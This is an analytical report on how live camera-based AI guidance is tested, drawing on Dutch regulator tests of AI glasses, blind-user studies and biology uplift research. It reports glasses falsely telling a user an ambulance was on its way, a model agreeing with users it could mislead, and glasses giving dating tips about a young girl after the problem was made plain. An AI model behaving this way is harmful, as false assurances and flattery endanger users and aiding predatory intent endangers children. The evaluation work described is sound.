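Recognising friends is the hardest benefit to keep without affecting strangers. An assistant could name only people who had agreed to it, and store their face signatures on the user's phone. This would be much better than searching the whole internet, and might well be worth having for a blind user. But the glasses would still have to measure a passer-by's face to find out that it isn't one of those friends.

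## User studies and product tests of live guidance

Real-time guidance is step-by-step help with a physical task from a model that is watching the task. The model can give bad advice that hurts the user or someone nearby, or good advice to someone who wants to do harm. These risks need separate evidence because an error that makes the model dangerous to an honest engineer, such as misreading a gauge, also makes it less useful to a saboteur.

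### A staged emergency with camera glasses

The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), tested six pairs of AI camera glasses in September and October 2026. According to Leudal.nieuws.nl's *AP raadt aankoop AI-camerabrillen af* (2026), the AP tested two of them at length in staged situations where people's safety was at stake.

In one of these, a user asked for advice during a simulated resuscitation. One pair of glasses answered several times that an ambulance was already on its way, although nobody had called one. The authority warned that such a mistake could delay help in a real emergency. Hart van Nederland's *AP waarschuwt gebruikers voor gevaren van AI-camerabrillen* (2026) points out that a user who believes the answer has no reason to call 112, the emergency number.

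A test with a photograph could easily miss this. Suppose a tester shows the model a picture of someone lying on the floor, asks how to give chest compressions and checks the answer against a first aid manual. The instructions might be correct, and the tester might take the sentence about the ambulance as simple reassurance. To mark it as false, the tester has to know whether the product can call for help and whether it did. Some glasses can place phone calls, which makes the claim more believable.

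The glasses also repeated the claim, which a test that scores only one answer would not show.

The camera may not have contributed to the mistake, though, since a voice assistant without one might have said the same thing. Glasses also differ in what they send to the model. *AI-Powered SmartGlasses*, by the camera-testing company DXOMARK, explains that the AI may analyse a still image or a live stream, depending on the product. The Dutch results are therefore good evidence that glasses on sale can give dangerous advice, but they only weakly support the claim that video makes a model's advice worse.

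The authority also found mistakes in reading medicine leaflets and interpreting extreme weather warnings. In another test, the glasses failed to act on safety warnings for young children's toys. Developers could look for many of these errors with still images by photographing a few hundred leaflets and labels and comparing the model's answers with the printed text. The photos would have to resemble what glasses capture, such as a creased leaflet held at arm's length in a dim bathroom. They would also have to reach the model at the same level of detail as live video, or it could read a leaflet correctly in the test and misread it through the camera.

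The authority did not name the glasses, because it had examined only a sample. Their prices ranged from under €100 to over €500, according to KBY Technologies' *AI Camera Glasses* (2026), and a spokesperson declined to link any result to a price. Six unnamed models, only two of them tested at length, are not enough to establish a failure rate. The tests do show that these failures happen in products people can buy, which a reader could not learn from a model card without results for live use.

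### Faults outside the model

The recording lights also had problems. Only one of the six pairs of glasses had a light that stood out from some distance in everyday lighting, according to *The Dutch data protection authority's tests of six AI camera glasses* (2026), a summary of the authority's report by the anoni.net community. Most of the others used a white light, and some lights were too dim or didn't blink. Five of the six pairs kept recording when testers covered the light, although the manufacturers said this shouldn't be possible.

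Five of the six pairs kept recording, but the sample is very small. If the six were randomly selected from all the models on sale, a 95 percent confidence interval for the share that keep recording would run from about 36 percent to over 99 percent. The sixth pair shows that a manufacturer can make this safeguard work.

The Dutch consumers' association, the Consumentenbond, ran its own tests of Meta's glasses. IO+'s *Consumer Association warns* reports that the association could still record with a sticker over the light after Meta's privacy update of 2 September, despite the company's promised camera shut-off. The Consumentenbond's *Camerabril stuurt ongefilterde foto's naar Meta* (2026) also reports that the glasses did not automatically obscure bystanders' faces when the wearer asked the AI a question. Google promises to redact faces in the same situation, and the Dutch result is a good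 reason for someone outside Google to test whether it does.

All the AI features the authority tested sent data to external servers, mostly outside the EU. One pair of glasses sent traffic to a server in China, although the app's privacy statement named Singapore. Users also received too little information about which AI models handled their data. This is a safety problem as well as a privacy problem, because a buyer who doesn't know which model the glasses use can't look up its system card, and so can't benefit from published still-image results, however good they are.

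Several pairs of glasses had a serious security flaw that let someone nearby connect to them without the owner's login details, take photographs and videos, and copy recordings the owner had not yet moved to a phone. One pair made a recording during the tests without the user noticing. Testing the model alone can't reveal faults like these, whatever type of input the test uses.

### Advice not to buy, and calls for a ban

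On 19 November 2026 the authority advised consumers not to buy AI camera glasses for general use for now, and advised owners of shops and other premises to ban them in their house rules. But the glasses stayed on sale, and the digital rights group Bits of Freedom objected the same day.

In Bits of Freedom's *Toezichthouder laat, ondanks veiligheidsrisico's, gluurbrillen op de markt* (2026), director Evelyn Austin argues that the authority's job is to enforce privacy law and that consumers can get product reviews elsewhere. The authority had said two months earlier that filming other people with camera glasses is almost always forbidden, and it now called the risks very large. Austin concludes that the glasses should be taken off the market.

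The authority may not be able to impose a complete ban alone. It can fine companies for processing personal data unlawfully, but such a ban is a matter for product safety regulators, according to InternetUA's *Регулятор у Нідерландах закликав не купувати розумні окуляри з ШІ* (2026), which relays a Reuters report. The authority has not ruled out a ban, but says it would have to be lawful, workable and proportionate, and take account of blind and low-vision users. Its vice-chair, Monique Verdier, argued that banning everything gives society some breathing space at first but can't last.

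Bits of Freedom has the stronger argument about enforcement. Fines don't require a ban, and the authority's advice gives manufacturers little reason to compete on safety because it names no brands. The maker of the one pair with a clearly visible light gets no credit, and the maker of the pair that reported a nonexistent ambulance loses no more sales than its competitors.

Darroch (2026) reported in *Privacy campaigners to ask court to ban sale of Meta AI glasses* that two Dutch organisations, Offlimits and The Firewall, want a judge to stop Meta selling its glasses in the Netherlands. They argue that the glasses breach criminal laws against filming people without their consent. Germany's federation of consumer organisations sued Ray-Ban in November, arguing that its online shop doesn't warn buyers that they may be legally responsible for the data they collect about others. The federation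 has also begun proceedings against Meta over its advertising and the recording light.

German law bans devices that are especially suited to secret recording. The country's regulator considers glasses with an indicator light to fall outside the ban. The Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, wants the ban to cover any device technically able to record unnoticed, with an exception for people with disabilities. If five of six pairs keep recording when a sticker covers the light, most such glasses would be legal under the regulator's interpretation but banned under the Bundesrat's proposal, apart from that exception.

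The reported arguments in all these cases are about filming and personal data. None is about bad first aid advice.

### Blind and low-vision users

The Dutch authority also sees good uses for the glasses, especially for people who have poor sight or difficulty reading. Vincent van Itallie, who has been blind all his life, told the Dutch current affairs programme EenVandaag that he can now go out much more independently (*Veel zorgen om 'gluurbrillen' vanwege privacy*, 2026). He uses the glasses alongside his cane and guide dog. One person's experience can't show how often the glasses are wrong, but it does show that a ban would make him less independent.

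Chang, Natalie and colleagues (2025) studied ChatGPT's live camera mode in *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance*. Eight blind or visually impaired people used it in unfamiliar places, indoors and outdoors, for tasks such as finding objects and recognising landmarks. The mode worked well when the scene was still but was much worse at describing changes as they happened.

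The model also made mistakes about distances and where things were, but participants still found its descriptions useful alongside their usual ways of getting around. Someone with a cane can discover that a door is further away than described, but the same error could harm someone who relies on the model alone.

In conversation, the model also sometimes responded as if users could see, invented details, and tended to agree with what users said. Agreement is especially dangerous when the user can't check the answer. If a user asks, "The path is clear now, isn't it?", the model may wrongly say yes, and a test that uses only neutral questions won't catch this.

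Eight participants are enough to find common kinds of error but not to measure how often they occur. A problem that affects one user in ten has a 43 percent chance of not appearing among eight users (0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43). The model behind the camera mode may also have changed since the study, although ChatGPT users with the camera on still use Advanced Voice, as the participants did.

Even a correct answer about distance can be wrong by the time the user hears it. Suppose the latest frame is up to one second old, the model takes another second to reply, and the spoken answer lasts two seconds. Someone walking at 1.2 metres per second covers

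1.2 × 4 = 4.8 metres

in that time. "There is a step three metres ahead" would then reach the user after the step. The same words about a photograph would count as correct, because the photograph doesn't move.

### Noticing danger in time

A user who can't see a hazard, or is looking elsewhere, won't ask about it. Single-image assessments rarely test whether a model can detect the hazard, start a warning without being asked and finish it while it is still useful.

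*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models could recognise physical risks and call for someone to step in. The researchers used image and video generators to turn real accounts of injuries into scenes, including videos that change from safe to unsafe. In these videos, the right response changes from silence to a warning partway through, and a single still can't test whether the model gives the warning at the right time.

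*Can Multi-Modal LLMs Provide Live Step-by-Step Task Guidance?* (Bhattacharyya, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests live guidance using recordings of people cooking. The researchers marked when each of the cooks' mistakes became visible. A model has to give the next instruction, notice when the cook has finished a step and point out mistakes as they happen. The researchers found that existing models struggled, partly because most respond only after a user speaks. The cooks can't react to the model, so the test measures whether it notices a mistake, but not whether its advice would have helped the cook correct it.

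How much a model's speed matters depends on the hazard. If a listener needs one second to react, the total delay in the walking example is five seconds. The table shows how much time remains after that delay in three invented cases.

| Situation | Time from first visible sign to harm | Time left after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Oil in a pan starts to smoke | 60 seconds | 55 seconds |
| A blind user walks towards an open hatch, visible from 6 metres | 5 seconds | None |
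| A hand moves towards a live terminal | 1 second | None |

A live assistant could be very helpful with the pan even if it took twice as long to respond. No plausible improvement in speed would be enough for the terminal, so the model has to ask whether the power is off before the user opens the cover. A developer could test that with a single photograph of the closed cover, by checking whether the model mentions the power before it explains how to remove the screws. Still images are therefore quite useful for testing precautions, but much less useful for testing warnings.

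A false alarm rate that looks excellent on still images can be too high for live video. A model that wrongly sees danger in 0.5 percent of harmless images correctly passes the other 99.5 percent. In a 20-minute session at one frame per second, the same model would check 1,200 frames. If all of them were harmless and it spoke each time it saw danger, the user would hear six false warnings. People who hear that many while making dinner will probably stop listening or switch the feature off.

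In practice, false alarms would come in groups because neighbouring frames look alike, and software can suppress repeated warnings. Six is therefore an overestimate for many products, but a test still has to count false alarms per session to find the actual number.

### Good advice for someone who means harm

One of the Dutch tests concerns the second risk. A tester showed the glasses an AI-generated picture of a young girl and said he wanted a date. The glasses gave him tips, and when he stressed that the age difference was rather large, they advised him to ask how old she was. A spokesperson told the news agency ANP that the testers stopped there because they had seen enough.

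The first request is benign, and a developer could easily find this failure with one still image. The second message is more worrying because it made the problem plain and the glasses still helped. A single-image assessment would have ended before he sent it. Hart van Nederland says these glasses were a different pair from the ones that made up the ambulance. If both tests were among the longer ones, both pairs that the authority tested at length failed at least one serious test.

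More severe misuse involves skilled physical work, and the most careful evidence on this comes from biology. In the *Virology Capabilities Test* (2025), Götting, Medeiros and colleagues asked models 322 questions about practical virology laboratory problems, many of them with a picture. OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8 percent correctly. Expert virologists, who could use the internet and answered questions in their own specialities, averaged 22.1 percent. On this evidence, a model in 2025 could already troubleshoot from a still image better than most specialists.

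But answering questions about laboratory work is different from helping a beginner do it. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models can help beginners in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a preregistered randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group had help from AI models and the other had only the internet. The trial compared how many people in each group completed a core set of tasks.

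Only 5.2 percent of the group with AI did, or about four people, compared with 6.6 percent of the group without it, or about five. The difference could easily be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it. That difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

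The null result is reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a useful effect. When the researchers pooled the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have reduced a novice's chances or more than doubled them. The trial tested models from mid-2025, and those available in late 2026 are far more capable.

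Together, the virology test and the trial suggest that a high score on pictures and questions can overstate how much a model helps in practice. With the Dutch glasses, however, a good score on pictures could easily have understated the danger to users. A developer therefore can't correct still-image results by assuming that they always err in the same direction.

### What a camera might add at the bench

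The trial compared people who had AI with people who didn't. No group had a live camera, so the trial didn't measure what letting the AI watch the work would add.

There are good reasons to expect live guidance to have some effect. A model with a live view of the bench doesn't depend on the novice's description, and it might detect a mistake several steps before the novice does. That would remove one of the more likely reasons a model can outscore experts on written questions yet fail to help a novice.

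Much laboratory work depends on manual skill that people can't learn from advice alone. A model that receives one frame per second will also miss quick movements. If novices in the trial failed mainly because they lacked manual skill, guidance through a camera might not help them much.

The errors that blind participants found are weak evidence that a model's mistakes would prevent misuse. A wrong distance matters to someone who is walking because there may be no time to ask again, while someone at a lab bench can usually stop, move the camera closer and repeat the question. A model that is too slow to guide a pedestrian safely could still be fast enough to help with an experiment that takes all afternoon.

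Refusals are also harder to test in this setting. A person who wants to cause harm might never state the aim, and might ask only whether a liquid looks right or whether it is time for the next step. The same questions would be innocent in a school laboratory, and a model that refused them all would be useless to students and technicians. The model would therefore have to infer the person's purpose from the whole session, possibly after the most revealing part had dropped out of its context window.

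Researchers could use harmless tasks that need similar skills to measure the effect of a camera. They could randomly assign novices to use the same model with text only, with text and photographs, or with a live camera. Comparing the photograph and live-camera groups would test whether results from still images hold for live video. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in success from 55 to 70 percent, roughly the size of the difference for growing cells, each group would need about 160 people, more than the entire trial by Hong and colleagues included.
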